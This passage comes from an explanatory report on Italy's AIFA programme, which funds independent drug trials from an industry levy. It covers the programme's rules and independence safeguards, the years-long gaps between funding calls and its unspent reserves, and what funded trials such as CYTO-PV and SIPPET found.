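In 2005 AIFA described itself as an "independent sponsor" with overall responsibility for the research. The 2018 contract gives the sponsor's legal responsibilities to the applicant's institution alone. This limits AIFA's role in conducting the trial, but the research office must still approve changes to the protocol and budget for the grant to continue.

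The last payment depends on a final report to AIFA, not on a published paper. EU law requires the sponsor of a drug trial to post a summary of its results in a public database within a year of the trial's end. AIFA also has the right to use the data, so it can make the results known if the researchers do not. Linking the last 10% to publication would give researchers a stronger incentive to publish and reduce AIFA's discretion over a report whose findings it might dislike.

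### The decrees on non-profit trials

A ministerial decree of 17 December 2004 defined the non-profit trial. According to *Clinical research activities during COVID-19*, an account from an Italian cancer institute, the sponsor must be a non-profit organisation, cannot hold the drug's marketing authorisation, and owns the data. Nobody could use the trial for profit or for the industrial development of a drug. In return, the health service paid for the drugs, and the sponsor paid no fees for ethics review or authorisation.

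The decree helped researchers to run trials cheaply. *Rationale and design of an independent randomised controlled trial* (Nosè, Accordini and colleagues, 2009) describes one in patients whose schizophrenia had not responded well enough to the drug clozapine. The team added either aripiprazole, a newer antipsychotic, or haloperidol, an older one. Local health authorities paid for all three drugs, as they would in ordinary care, and the team randomised more than 100 patients on a low budget without company support. The decree gives studies funded by AIFA a second subsidy, because the grant does not have to cover drugs that the health service already pays for.

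This help did not cover unapproved uses of a drug, which independent researchers often want to test. The 2018 call left those costs to the trial's own budget or to a company willing to supply the drug. Under a decree of 30 November 2021, the health service now pays for trial drugs in any use it already reimburses, including unapproved uses that AIFA has accepted for reimbursement, according to Accelerating Clinical Trials in the EU's *Support mechanisms for non-commercial clinical trials*.

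The bigger change was to let companies use non-profit trials to win approval for new uses of their drugs, which the 2004 decree had prohibited. A law printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2019) allowed sponsors to transfer data and results for this purpose if the sponsor or the buyer repays the trial's direct and indirect costs. The 2021 decree regulates these transfers.

There is a good case for letting companies buy data from independent trials. If a trial finds that an old drug works against another disease, the company can use the data to seek approval without repeating the trial on more patients. But the company can also wait for the result and buy the data only if they are favourable, leaving the public to pay for the trials that fail. Researchers who hope for a buyer may also start to prefer questions that interest companies, which would defeat much of the purpose of the levy.

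The new rules are also hard to apply. The underlying law, as reproduced by Certifico, called for rules on trials that public and private sponsors run together. In *Ricerca clinica senza scopo di lucro in Italia*, Cagnazzo and Fagioli (2026) consider the framework a step forward but object to its restrictions on co-sponsorship. They also point to problems with reimbursable costs, patient consent and the administrative burden on non-profit sponsors.

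### How independent are the studies?

Companies still have some weaker means of influence, but they cannot choose the study, the researcher or the comparator, the choices that give them the most influence over their own trials.

Researchers' own ties to industry are the hardest to rule out. The ban on economic interests covers the maker of the drug being tested but does not clearly cover its competitors, and a doctor paid by a competitor might want the drug to fail. The 2025 call does not define an economic interest, so it is unclear whether a lecture fee or a grant to the doctor's department would count. Hospitals also have ties to industry, since they earn money from commercial trials. The 2021 decree lets them use some of that money to support non-commercial trials.

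A ban on all industry ties would be difficult to apply. AIFA requires applicants to have experience of running drug trials, and since industry funds most trials, many doctors will have gained that experience by working for companies. AIFA instead relies on applicants to declare their ties, and a researcher who makes a false declaration can lose the grant and be prosecuted. Comparing the declarations with companies' records of payments to doctors could test this safeguard, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

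A company can also influence a trial by supplying the drug or refusing to. Blinded trials need packs that look alike, and the manufacturer is often best placed to make them. If it refuses, a trial it doesn't want may become slower and more expensive. If it agrees, the researcher has some reason to be grateful, though AIFA reduces the grant by the value of any support that arrives after the application. This is probably a minor problem, because the studies of company funding discussed earlier found exaggerated effects where the funder could influence the trial, rather than in every trial to which a company had contributed.

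Direct funding by companies was a more serious exception. In 2006 and 2007 companies could put money into individual studies of orphan drugs, potentially including their own. For most other subjects they could fund only a whole subject or area, not a particular study, and AIFA promised to publish the contributions. A company could still increase the money available for subjects it liked. By 2018 AIFA had ended both kinds of funding and allowed companies to supply only drugs.

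The government has influence too. Article 48 places AIFA under the direction of the health ministry. As first enacted, it also had the minister appoint the director general, who chose the outside experts in the early calls. In PRP Channel's *Al via il bando AIFA 2018*, Luca Li Bassi, the director general at the time, said the 2018 call followed the guidelines of the "new pharmaceutical governance", apparently a reference to national drug policy. A government can reasonably direct public research towards its health priorities, and the call documents give ministers no say over individual projects. But a minister could keep an awkward subject out of a call without anyone noticing, because the documents do not record which subjects AIFA considered and rejected.

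AIFA's own interests are the most important remaining concern. The 2018 call invited head-to-head trials of drugs that cost the health service a lot, partly to find out whether some treatments were interchangeable. A trial showing that they were would strengthen AIFA's position in price negotiations. AIFA might also be reluctant to fund a trial that could show it had been wrong to approve a drug or to pay so much for it. It authorises the trials it funds, and if it withdraws authorisation, the grant ends. In 2006 it set aside part of the fund for questions that the board would choose outside the competition.

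AIFA publishes its criteria and rankings, screens its reviewers for conflicts and leaves the conduct of the trial to the researchers. These safeguards make it difficult for AIFA to determine a result, but they do less to prevent it from avoiding a research question. The 2017 procedure protected better against this because software chose the first reviewers and independent experts drew up the ranking. A panel made up mostly of AIFA staff may understand drug regulation better and have fewer ties to companies, but it cannot provide an outside check on AIFA.

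AIFA has also promised less openness over time. In 2005 it promised to publish the research commission's minutes and the reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals. In 2007 it told researchers that it would not send them the reasons for its decisions on their letters of intent. In its 2025 call it promised only a ranking of the projects that qualified. Without seeing the rejected proposals, the reasons for AIFA's decisions and a record of any changes the board made, outsiders cannot tell whether AIFA has turned down good studies because their results might have embarrassed it.

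## Why did much of the Italian money wait years to be spent?

Much of the money waited because AIFA did not invite researchers to apply for it. Companies pay the levy every April, but AIFA has twice let several years pass between general rounds of grants. At the end of 2025 it held about €119 million for research, and more than half of that was not assigned to any call for proposals. Slow trials explain a smaller part of the delay.

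### Two long gaps

The totals for the early calls come from GIMBE (2015), an Italian foundation that promotes evidence-based medicine. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) counts 282 studies from the nine calls up to 2018, which leaves about 51 for the last three. The applicant numbers for 2016 and 2017 come from *La ricerca clinica in Italia*.

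| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| 2005, 2006 and 2007 | 151 studies for about €78 million |
| 2008 and 2010 | 56 studies for roughly €20 million |
| 2012 | 24 studies for just over €12 million |
| 2016, 2017 and 2018 | About 51 studies, with 343 applications in 2016 and 428 in 2017 |
| 2025, rare diseases | 19 studies for €17.6 million, from 100 proposals |
| 2025, resistant infections and precision medicine | 107 proposals for €20 million, undecided in mid-June 2026 |

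In the programme's early years, AIFA usually took less than a year to get from opening a call to signing contracts, according to *Interrogazioni orali con carattere d'urgenza*, by the senators Dirindin, Maturani and colleagues (2015). They asked the government what had gone wrong with the sixth call, which AIFA (2012) had issued three years earlier. About 100 researchers had reached the final stage and were still waiting for a decision. The senators warned that medicine had moved on in the meantime and that some of the proposals might be out of date. They wanted AIFA to finish the call, go back to issuing one every year, and disclose how much money it had not used. The answer, as GIMBE reported it, was about €38 million for 2010 to 2015.

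AIFA brought in the health ministry's research directorate to assess the proposals, and AIFA's board approved the ranking on 10 March 2016, four years after the call opened. A few days earlier, Mario Melazzini, the agency's president, had promised to open another call by the end of the summer or soon after, and to keep to that deadline every year (AIFA, *Conferenza Nazionale GIMBE 2016*, 2016).

AIFA issued three calls after that, although the 2018 call did not appear in the official journal until 2019, as PRP Channel reported. Plenty of researchers wanted the money. Even if all 51 grants had gone to the 771 applications from 2016 and 2017, fewer than 7% would have succeeded.

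The second gap came between 2018 and 2025. AIFA's annual accounts, *Bilancio di esercizio e nota integrativa al 31/12/2025* (2026), list no general call in that period but do show some narrower funding. In January 2021 the board approved €2.8 million for research on monoclonal antibodies (antibodies made in a laboratory) as a treatment for COVID-19, which AIFA divided among four projects. A week later it approved about €700,000 for two studies of COVID-19 vaccination, one in care home residents and one in people on dialysis. This money came from a separate fund for scientific projects. Although the research was urgent, AIFA still held €1.6 million of the antibody money almost five years later.

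The accounts also list a 2023 call on cancer, heart disease and diseases of the brain's blood vessels. AIFA had €10.5 million set aside for it at the start of 2025 and paid €172,000 during the year.

In 2025 AIFA returned to larger calls. The first of these was also its first call devoted entirely to rare diseases, and AIFA funded it from the levy's extra 2%. Researchers submitted 100 proposals by the 23 July deadline (AIFA, 2025). Almost eleven months later, AIFA approved 19 of them, with an average grant of €924,000 (AIFA, 2026).

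The other call covers treatment-resistant infections and precision medicine, which uses genetic and other differences between patients to choose their treatment. In November 2025, AIFA reported 75 proposals on precision medicine and 32 on resistant infections (AIFA, 2025). In mid-June 2026, it was still checking which proposals were eligible, the step before scoring.

### How much is waiting

AIFA has spent little on independent research compared with its income. It spent €3.5 million in 2022 and €4.6 million in 2023, according to its *Costi della produzione* for those years, and €6.4 million in 2024 and €3.9 million in 2025, according to the later edition. In 2025 it set aside €18.6 million of the levy for general research and rare diseases, nearly five times what it spent that year.

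AIFA's deferred income, the money it holds back for later years, reached €167.7 million at the end of 2025, and about 71% of it was for research. Most of the rest was for computer systems and running costs.

| Research money held at the end of 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Calls up to 2018 | 7.86 |
| 2023 call on cancer and cardiovascular disease | 11.04 |
| 2025 call on rare diseases | 17.80 |
| 2025 call on resistant infections and precision medicine | 20.00 |
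| From the original 5%, not assigned to a call | 31.06 |
| From the extra 2%, not assigned to a call | 31.37 |
| Total | 119.13 |

The €62.4 million that AIFA had not assigned to any call would pay for about 67 more studies of the average size it approved in June 2026. Half of that money comes from the extra 2%. Judging by each year's levy, AIFA had collected about €49 million from this source between 2022 and the end of 2025 and had spent none of it.

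AIFA's board of auditors, whose three members are chosen by two ministries and the regions, has criticised the delays. In the published report on 2025, the auditors urged the agency to speed up its procedures, because some of the research money dated from 2016 and a smaller amount from 2008. They also told it to improve its capacity to spend, and repeated their request from the year before for better planning. AIFA ended 2025 with a surplus of €37.6 million, 19% more than in 2024.

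AIFA still held €1.2 million from its oldest calls, those of 2008 and 2010 (the second is listed in the accounts as 2009). This was about 1% of the total, and it did not change during 2025. AIFA should either pay the money out or release it for new studies, but the €62.4 million not assigned to any call is a much bigger problem.

### What slow trials explain

Drug trials are slow to start. *La ricerca indipendente?* (Tognaccini, 2016) reports a follow-up by GIMBE and AIFA of the 207 studies from the first five calls. On average, 515 days passed between AIFA's approval of a grant and the start of the study. By 2016, researchers had completed 124 of the studies, stopped 44 early and were still running 36. Three had never begun.

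AIFA had paid about €9.6 million to the studies that stopped early. The largest share, €3.4 million, went to studies that could not recruit enough patients. Another €1.3 million went to studies that could not get the drug or the placebo, and €0.5 million to studies whose research question had become obsolete. Obsolescence can only become a bigger problem if AIFA takes four years to choose which studies to fund.

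AIFA pays in instalments as a trial reaches its milestones, so a trial that starts late or recruits slowly delays the spending. In 2025, two-thirds of AIFA's research spending went to studies from the 2016 call. That year, €3.4 million came back into the fund from projects that had closed without using their whole grant, almost as much as AIFA spent on research.

A publication requirement may have delayed the final payments. Sandra Petraglia, who ran AIFA's research office in 2016, told Tognaccini that contracts under the 2012 call made the last instalment depend on publication in a scientific journal. AIFA therefore had to hold the money until a journal accepted the paper, and it still had €600,000 from that call at the end of 2025. It had dropped the requirement by 2018.

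Some unspent money is therefore normal, and AIFA would be reckless to promise grants it could not cover. Suppose it awarded €18.6 million every year, the amount it put aside in 2025, and paid each grant evenly over four and a half years, allowing 515 days to get started and three years for the trial. AIFA would then always be holding about €42 million for unfinished studies.

The actual balance was almost three times as large, and little of it was for unfinished studies. Only €18.9 million was for calls from 2023 and earlier, while €37.8 million was for the two 2025 calls, for which AIFA had not yet chosen the winners. This suggests that slow trials were not the main problem, since most of the money would then have been in grants that AIFA had already awarded.

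### Why AIFA issued so few calls

In 2016, AIFA explained the delay by saying it had less money. Its research budget had fallen from about €35 million in 2005 to less than €10 million in 2009, according to GIMBE's figures. Petraglia said the research share of the fund had not changed, so the budget fell when companies spent less on promotion. A smaller budget could explain smaller funding calls, but not why AIFA had left €38 million unused.

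Tognaccini also links the smaller budgets to a 38% fall in non-profit studies in Italy between 2008 and 2012. AIFA's calls can explain only part of that fall, because Italy approved 1,381 non-profit trials in those five years, while AIFA's first five calls funded 207 studies in total.

A shortage of staff is a more plausible cause. Each call brings AIFA years of work, from checking the proposals to monitoring the studies. The agency budgeted for 664 permanent staff in 2025 but had 581 at the end of the year. COVID-19 probably also took up much of its time in 2020 and 2021. But AIFA opened no general call in 2022, when it had 604 staff at the end of the year, and opened two large calls in 2025 with fewer people. The research office itself may have been short of staff, but AIFA could then have moved people there.

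Changes of leadership may have contributed to the second gap, although the timing fits poorly. An agency without a permanent head might well postpone a large new programme. AIFA paid its director general €222,000 in 2022 but only €15,000 in 2023, and a substitute sent the 2022 accounts to the auditors, according to their report, published by AIFA. The agency now has a president and two directors, one for technical and scientific matters and one for administration. But by the start of 2023 almost four years had already passed since the last general call, and AIFA dates its call on cancer and cardiovascular disease to that year.

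GIMBE's findings on stopped and unpublished studies cannot have caused the first gap by making AIFA doubt that independent research was worth the money, because GIMBE released them after the 2012 call had already stalled. The findings did cause a public argument about waste, in which Carlo Tomino and Giuseppe Traversa, two researchers who had managed the programme, defended it. But GIMBE's president, Nino Cartabellotta, said that he had never questioned the need for the programme, and in 2015 he had asked for a call every year.

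The argument may have made AIFA more cautious. Melazzini said that the agency could not afford to waste "a single cent" and that researchers who broke the new conditions would have to return their grants. Such caution can also hold back research, because unspent money produces no evidence. Still, AIFA's presidents have publicly supported independent research. In July 2025 its current president, Robert Nisticò, asked for a call every year, much as Melazzini had done nine years earlier.

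Neither president's wish has become a rule. The research office's list of procedures from May 2026 described its calls as periodic but impossible to schedule, and gave no time limit for completing them (AIFA, 2026). An earlier AIFA list divided the work on each call into four phases, also without a time limit. AIFA therefore has no deadline for offering the levy money to researchers, although companies have an annual deadline for paying it.

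The lack of a deadline for opening calls is the most convincing explanation, because it applies to both gaps. Staff shortages, a pandemic or a change of director might delay any public programme by a year or so, but without a deadline, AIFA's delays could last much longer. Senators could ask questions and auditors could make recommendations, but neither could require the agency to open a call.

Because the money was earmarked for research, AIFA could not spend it on anything else, and it was still available when the calls resumed. When Parliament raised the levy in 2021, it listed five uses for the extra 2% but set no deadline for spending it. The first four years of payments passed before AIFA chose any studies.

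## What did the Italian studies find, and did they change treatment?

Several studies that AIFA funded from the levy changed treatment or gave doctors better evidence for what they were already doing. One provided the first randomised evidence for a treatment target in a rare blood cancer. Another led the health service to offer a low dose of the drug rituximab to everyone with a particular complication of hepatitis C. A haemophilia trial changed prescribing in Italy and the United States, although the European regulator saw no reason for doctors to change their practice. But most published findings were preliminary, and the best evidence on results covers only rare disease projects from the first three funding calls.

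### What became of 62 projects

The fullest account is *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, which Giuseppe Traversa and three colleagues published in 2016. They followed the 64 rare disease projects that AIFA had approved between 2005 and 2007, which cost €13.7 million in total, or about €214,000 each. Two projects never had a signed contract. For the other 62, the team searched for journal articles published by the end of November 2015.

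The projects were well designed for research on rare diseases. Thirty-nine were randomised, of which 22 compared one active treatment with another and 17 compared a treatment with a placebo or no treatment. The other 23 had no control group. The median planned size was 60 patients, which is small for a drug trial but about twice the median of 29 for rare disease trials in the main American registry. Only about a third of the registry's rare disease trials were randomised.

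By the cut-off date, researchers had published results from 39 of the 62 projects (63%). The median time from contract to publication was 74 months, so a much larger share of the older projects had published results.

| Call | Projects | Published by November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 2006 | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| 2007 | 19 | 8 (42%) |

Traversa and colleagues also estimated that a project had a 77% chance of publication within nine years. In the raw figure of 63%, recent projects count as unpublished even if their researchers have had little time to finish. To allow for this, the team used the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the chance of publication in each period only among projects they could still observe.

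For example, imagine ten projects that began nine years ago and ten that began five years ago. Four from each group publish within five years, leaving 60% of the 20 unpublished. Three of the six remaining older projects publish by year nine. The raw publication rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that half of the remaining newer projects will also publish in their next four years. That would leave 30% unpublished after nine years, so the estimated publication rate is 70%.

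The 77% is therefore partly a forecast, which will be right if the later projects progress as quickly as the earlier ones. The last part of the estimate depends on the few projects that the team could follow for nine years.

The team considered its publication rate high by international standards. It compared the rate with, among others, that of 894 randomised trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 59% of which were published in full over a median of almost 12 years. But AIFA's group also included 23 uncontrolled studies, 18 of which had been published. Only 21 of its 39 randomised trials (54%) had been published, though they had had less time than the trials in the comparison. AIFA's record therefore looks respectable but not exceptional, even though its contracts committed researchers to publish.

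### How many settled a question?

The team read each paper and graded what it meant for treatment.

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Potential breakthrough | 4 |
| Conclusive, supporting a treatment already in use | 6 |
| Conclusive, against a treatment already in use | 6 |
| Preliminary, needing confirmation | 23 |
| Nothing published | 23 |

The six studies that counted against existing treatments are a good argument for independent funding. Traversa and colleagues point out that when doctors already prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, its maker gains few sales from a favourable trial and loses some from an unfavourable one. But patients and the health service can benefit as much from learning that a treatment doesn't work as from finding one that does.

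The grades are less reliable than the publication figures. The team based them on the researchers' own conclusions about their work, and researchers have an incentive to present their findings as important. Traversa was also judging a programme he had helped manage. Grading by independent specialists who didn't know who had funded the studies would have been a better test.

The follow-up also had no control group of similar projects without AIFA's money. AIFA could use its own records to compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. If many of the rejected studies went ahead anyway and produced equally useful results, the grants made less difference than they appear to in the follow-up.

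If the grades are accurate, 16 of the 62 projects had produced a conclusive result or a potential breakthrough by late 2015. That works out at roughly €860,000 of AIFA's money for each, far less than the $35 million average for a late-stage trial. However, AIFA's spending understates the full cost, because the health service paid for many of the drugs and other organisations contributed to some of the studies.

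The randomised trials were more likely to produce conclusive results but took longer to publish. Although the numbers were too small to measure this difference precisely, the pattern makes sense. A funder can get a high publication rate by backing small uncontrolled studies, but many of these will need a larger trial to confirm them. If it wants to change treatment, it has to wait longer and accept that more of its studies may fail.

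The team also argued that AIFA's staged payments kept public money from being wasted when a study stopped early. That is too generous, because AIFA had paid €9.6 million to such studies in its first five calls. Some may have produced useful information, but the money was not simply returned.

### Testing a target in polycythaemia vera

Polycythaemia vera is a rare blood cancer in which the body makes too many red cells. This thickens the blood and puts patients at risk of clots, strokes and heart attacks. Doctors treat it by removing blood, prescribing an old drug called hydroxyurea, or both, and they track the haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells.

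Guidelines told doctors to keep patients' haematocrit below 45%. The advice came from a small 1978 study of past patients, and two much larger studies had since found no clear link between clots and any haematocrit below 52%. Many doctors did not follow the advice. *The CYTO-PV* (Marchioli, Finazzi and colleagues, 2011), the trial's design paper, reports that only 48% of patients in one of the larger studies were below the recommended level.

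No company had much reason to settle the question, since the answer would not help it sell a new drug. AIFA provided most of the money for a trial that settled it, and an Italian cancer research charity gave a further grant. In the trial, 26 Italian centres randomised patients, 365 in all, to a haematocrit target below 45% or a target of 45 to 50% (Marchioli, Finazzi and colleagues, 2012, *Cardiovascular Events and Intensity of Treatment in Polycythemia Vera*). The investigators alone controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

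After a median of 31 months, 5 of the 182 patients with the lower target had died of cardiovascular causes or had a major clot, compared with 18 of the 183 with the higher target. The rate was almost four times as high with the higher target (hazard ratio 3.91, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 10.53), at 4.4 events per 100 patients a year compared with 1.1. Doctors would therefore have to keep about 30 patients at the lower target for a year to prevent one event.

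The result is imprecise because it rests on 23 events. The investigators had planned to enrol 1,000 patients and follow them for five years, which they thought would be enough to detect a 30% reduction in risk. They closed the trial early because recruitment had slowed and trials of new drugs were competing for the same patients. Small trials that reach a clear result tend to exaggerate the effect, so the estimated reduction of about 74% is probably too large. Still, even the cautious end of the confidence interval is a 31% reduction, about what the investigators had set out to detect.

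The trial could not rule out long-term harm either. Six patients in the lower-target group developed myelofibrosis, a scarring of the bone marrow, compared with two in the higher-target group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the follow-up was too short to tell.

Traversa and colleagues graded this as a potential breakthrough, an odd description of a trial that supported the existing guideline. The trial was valuable because it replaced weak evidence with much better evidence when many doctors were ignoring the advice. Later reviews, including *Current and future treatment options for polycythemia vera* and *Emerging Significance and Implications of a Durable Complete Molecular Remission*, cite it in support of the 45% target. It probably led more doctors to follow the guideline, but measuring that would require surveying patients' haematocrit before and after the trial.

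### A transplant regimen, a gene therapy and a lower dose

Traversa and colleagues describe another potential breakthrough, in acute myeloid leukaemia. Before a transplant of blood-forming cells from a donor, doctors use powerful drugs to destroy the patient's bone marrow. The standard combination, busulfan and cyclophosphamide, killed a substantial number of patients. Researchers randomised 252 patients aged 40 to 65 to receive either that combination or busulfan with fludarabine.

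Within a year, 17.2% of patients on the standard combination had died of something other than a return of the leukaemia, compared with 7.9% of those on the alternative. That is about one fewer such death for every 11 patients given the alternative. The researchers concluded that the alternative should become the standard of care for older patients. But a gentler treatment might leave more leukaemia behind, so doctors would also need to consider relapses and overall survival.

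The gene therapy study treated children with ADA deficiency, an inherited lack of an enzyme that leaves them with almost no immune defences. The charity Telethon was already supporting the work, and AIFA added money so that more patients could receive the therapy. After four years, all ten patients were alive and eight no longer needed injections of the missing enzyme. Chance is an unlikely explanation for such good results in so severe a disease, although a study of ten patients without a control group would usually prove little.

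Telethon then made an agreement with a drug company to develop and sell the therapy. This appears to be the normal route. According to research cited by De Paola and colleagues, every rare-disease medicine that began outside industry and reached the European market did so after being transferred to a company. Public money can therefore fund part of a new therapy's development, but a company usually has to continue it, whereas a new way of using an old drug may not need a company.

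The best example of a study that changed treatment is one of low-dose rituximab for mixed cryoglobulinaemia. In this condition, which some people with hepatitis C develop, abnormal proteins in the blood inflame the vessels. AIFA funded the study in patients whose disease had resisted other treatment. Based on the results, it decided that the health service could provide this dose to all patients with the condition. This is the only study that Traversa and colleagues could link directly to a regulatory decision, although they acknowledged that there may have been others.

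AIFA could pay for a study that the manufacturer had little reason to run, and it had the authority to act on the result without a company having to apply. But every patient in this Phase II study received the low dose, so it could not show whether the usual dose would have worked better. Such evidence may be acceptable for a rare condition with few alternatives, but it is weaker than a large randomised trial would have provided.

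### The disputed haemophilia trial

Boys with severe haemophilia A lack factor VIII, a protein that makes blood clot. Doctors can replace it with a product made from donated plasma or with a recombinant one, made by genetically engineered cells. In about a third of newly treated patients, the immune system produces antibodies, known as inhibitors, that stop the replacement from working. This is the most serious complication of the treatment, and doctors had argued for decades over whether recombinant products caused it more often.

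The SIPPET trial was the first to test this by randomising patients. *A Randomized Trial of Factor VIII and Neutralizing Antibodies in Hemophilia A* (2016), by Peyvandi, Mannucci and colleagues, reports on 251 boys under six at 42 sites, all with little or no previous treatment. Inhibitors developed in 29 of the 125 who received plasma products and 47 of the 126 who received recombinant ones. After adjustment for differences in follow-up, the estimated risks were 26.8% and 44.5%. High-concentration inhibitors, the most troublesome kind, were also less common in the plasma group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

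Traversa and colleagues count SIPPET among AIFA's potential breakthroughs, but companies helped to fund it. LFB's press release *SIPPET* (2016) lists the financial supporters as the Italian health ministry and three companies, Grifols, Kedrion and LFB itself. All three made plasma products used in the trial, so the result favoured the companies that had helped to pay for it. LFB describes the grants as unrestricted and the trial as the investigators' own idea. If so, the companies had less opportunity to influence the result than in a trial they controlled, but the trial still addressed a question that some companies wanted answered.

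Germany's regulator asked for a European review six weeks after the results appeared. In *Factor VIII medicines* (2017), the European Medicines Agency concluded that there was no clear and consistent evidence of a difference between the two classes. It considered SIPPET alongside other trials and observational studies, and noted that SIPPET had tested only a few of the products on the market. It told doctors that the evidence did not justify changing practice and that they should judge each product separately.

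SIPPET's investigators disagree. In *Shaping hemophilia care*, Peyvandi, Palla and colleagues (2026) compare their trial with the main observational studies, using the share of newly treated patients who developed inhibitors.

| Study | Patients | Plasma products | Recombinant products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPPET, randomised | 251 | 26.8% | 44.5% |
| CANAL | 316 | 21% | 29% |
| RODIN | 574 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
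| FranceCoag | 395 | 22.5% | 31.6% or 50.1%, depending on the product |
| European and Canadian registries | 1,219 | 19.7% | 26.9% |

In the observational studies, doctors chose the product. If they gave plasma products to the boys they thought most likely to develop inhibitors, that would hide a real advantage of those products. Randomisation avoids that problem, so SIPPET deserves more weight than any one of the others. But the French figures support the European regulator's point that recombinant products differ from each other. The most reasonable reading is that the plasma products carried a lower risk than the recombinant ones then in use, and that the gap was probably smaller than the 18 percentage points in SIPPET; it was 7 points in the largest study.

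Many doctors changed what they prescribed. In an American survey cited by Peyvandi and colleagues, the use of recombinant products in new patients fell from 70% to 28%, although 60% of the doctors had reservations about the trial's design. Italian centres also reported using more plasma products. The International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis now conditionally recommends plasma products over standard recombinant ones for new patients with severe disease, but only the plasma products tested in SIPPET.

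Doctors can now delay or reduce a child's first doses of factor VIII by giving emicizumab, a newer drug that prevents bleeding without replacing the factor. In European registry data, the share of patients with severe haemophilia who developed inhibitors fell from 24% in 2016 to 6% in 2022, by which time 44% of new patients were taking emicizumab. Some inhibitors may only have been postponed, because many patients will still need factor VIII after an injury or during surgery. Even so, the choice that SIPPET tested now matters less often than when AIFA funded the trial.

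### Did one trial pay for the rest?

Traversa and colleagues suggested that SIPPET could save Italy more in one year than AIFA had spent on all 62 rare disease projects. They estimated that Italy spent €200 million on factor VIII in 2015, that recombinant products made up 80% of use, and that plasma products cost at least 30% less.

If 80% of the spending was on recombinant products, that came to €160 million. Replacing all these products with plasma products that cost 30% less would save €48 million a year, three and a half times the €13.7 million cost of the projects. The health service could cover that cost in one year by switching about 29% of its recombinant use.

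The arithmetic is right, but the trial doesn't support a switch on that scale. SIPPET enrolled young boys who were just starting treatment, and the risk of inhibitors is concentrated in the first few doses. The results give no medical reason to switch a man who has used a recombinant product for 20 years without trouble. Even new patients need not stay on plasma products for long. In a study of 87 patients who moved to a recombinant product after their first 50 days of treatment, only one developed an inhibitor.

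The saving would be much smaller if only new patients switched. If they accounted for 2% of recombinant use, switching them all would save just under €1 million a year, and the savings would take about 14 years to cover the cost of the projects. The 2% figure is probably too high, since few boys start treatment in any year and young children need small doses.

The estimate leaves out a saving that might be larger, from preventing inhibitors, which make haemophilia much more expensive to treat. For every 100 new patients, plasma products would prevent about 18 cases if SIPPET's figures are right, or about 7 if the registries are closer to the truth. A proper estimate would need to include the cost of treating each case and allow for emicizumab, which has reduced the number of cases left to prevent.

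Plasma products were also cheaper before the trial, so the health service could have saved the same money at any time by insisting on them. SIPPET made that policy easier to defend on medical grounds, but the European regulator then weakened the medical argument. Because AIFA was only one of several funders, it could not claim the whole saving even if there had been one. The programme may well have been worth its cost, but this calculation does not show that.

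### Trials that fall short

The published projects usually enrolled close to the planned number of patients, with a median difference of only five. This may not be true of all the projects, because researchers whose trials failed to recruit are less likely to have published. The polycythaemia vera trial was fortunate to get a clear answer from little more than a third of its intended patients.

The low-budget trial by Nosè and colleagues added aripiprazole or haloperidol to clozapine in patients with schizophrenia. Its main measure was how many patients stopped the treatment within three months. Its protocol does not mention a grant from AIFA.

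The researchers wanted 216 patients, enough for a good chance of detecting a fall in the dropout rate from 25% with haloperidol to 10% with aripiprazole. After 28 months, 38 sites had recruited 106. With about 100 patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a fall only if the rate dropped from 25% to 5%. It would probably miss a fall to 15%, which doctors would want to know about.

It was still the largest trial of its kind in a Western country, which suggests that the other evidence was weak. Free drugs and willing doctors make a trial cheap, but they don't guarantee enough patients. A levy can help by paying for more sites, more staff and a longer recruitment period. Funding fewer trials and making sure each is large enough might do more good.

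### What is still unknown

The rare disease projects were fewer than half of the 151 studies from AIFA's first three calls. The others included research on common diseases, where a useful result could affect far more patients. No comparable study seems to have traced what these other studies found, or what the roughly 130 studies from the six calls between 2008 and 2018 found. AIFA counts 111 studies of rare diseases or rare cancers up to 2018, which cost €43.5 million, so at least 49 of them are outside the follow-up. When De Paola and colleagues, who work at AIFA, described the programme's results in September 2026, their publication figures were still those for the original 62 projects.

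Some projects unpublished in 2015 have since produced results. A trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a disease that inflames children's skin and muscles, appeared in *The Lancet* just after the cut-off. It showed that the steroid prednisone worked better with either of two older drugs, ciclosporin or methotrexate, than alone. Another project, on preventing the return of a rare adrenal cancer after surgery, was designed to take at least six years.

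Other projects may never produce a paper. Traversa and colleagues found no public explanation for the studies that had stopped early, and could not tell whether the missing results were less favourable than the published ones. AIFA receives a final report from each completed study, so it could find out whether independent researchers publish selectively. This would be worth knowing because selective publication seems to account for much of the bias in company trials.

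It is also hard to say which studies would have happened without the levy. Of the four potential breakthroughs, the gene therapy already had a charity's support, and SIPPET had support from the health ministry and three companies. The levy probably mattered most to the polycythaemia vera trial, since AIFA was its main funder and no company had an obvious interest in the answer.

### Are independent rare disease trials in decline?

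De Paola and colleagues' figures show a much smaller change in non-commercial trials on rare diseases in Italy between 2022 and May 2026 than the "progressive structural contraction" they report.

| Non-commercial trials submitted in Italy | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 26 | 24 |
| Other diseases | 98 | 130 |
| Total | 124 | 154 |

The number of independent trials on rare diseases fell by two over three years. There were seven in the first five months of 2026, compared with ten expected at the 2025 rate, but chance alone would give seven or fewer about one time in five. The change in other diseases was clearer: independent researchers started many more trials on them, which reduced the share on rare diseases from 21% to 16%.

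The authors say that their data cannot explain this. New European rules on trial applications, which came into force during the period, seem a less likely cause than AIFA's long gap between general calls. The rules applied equally to trials on other diseases, and the number of those trials grew by a third. The gap is more plausible because few trials funded by the 2018 call would have been left to start by about 2023. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since the number of rare disease trials submitted by companies also fell, from 232 to 193.

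AIFA's recent grants will provide a better test. In June 2026 it approved 19 rare disease studies, too late to appear in these figures. That is almost as many as the non-commercial rare disease trials that all Italian researchers submitted in 2025. If most of the 19 are drug trials that would not have gone ahead without the levy, submissions should rise noticeably over the next two years.

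## How do other countries make industry pay for drug research?

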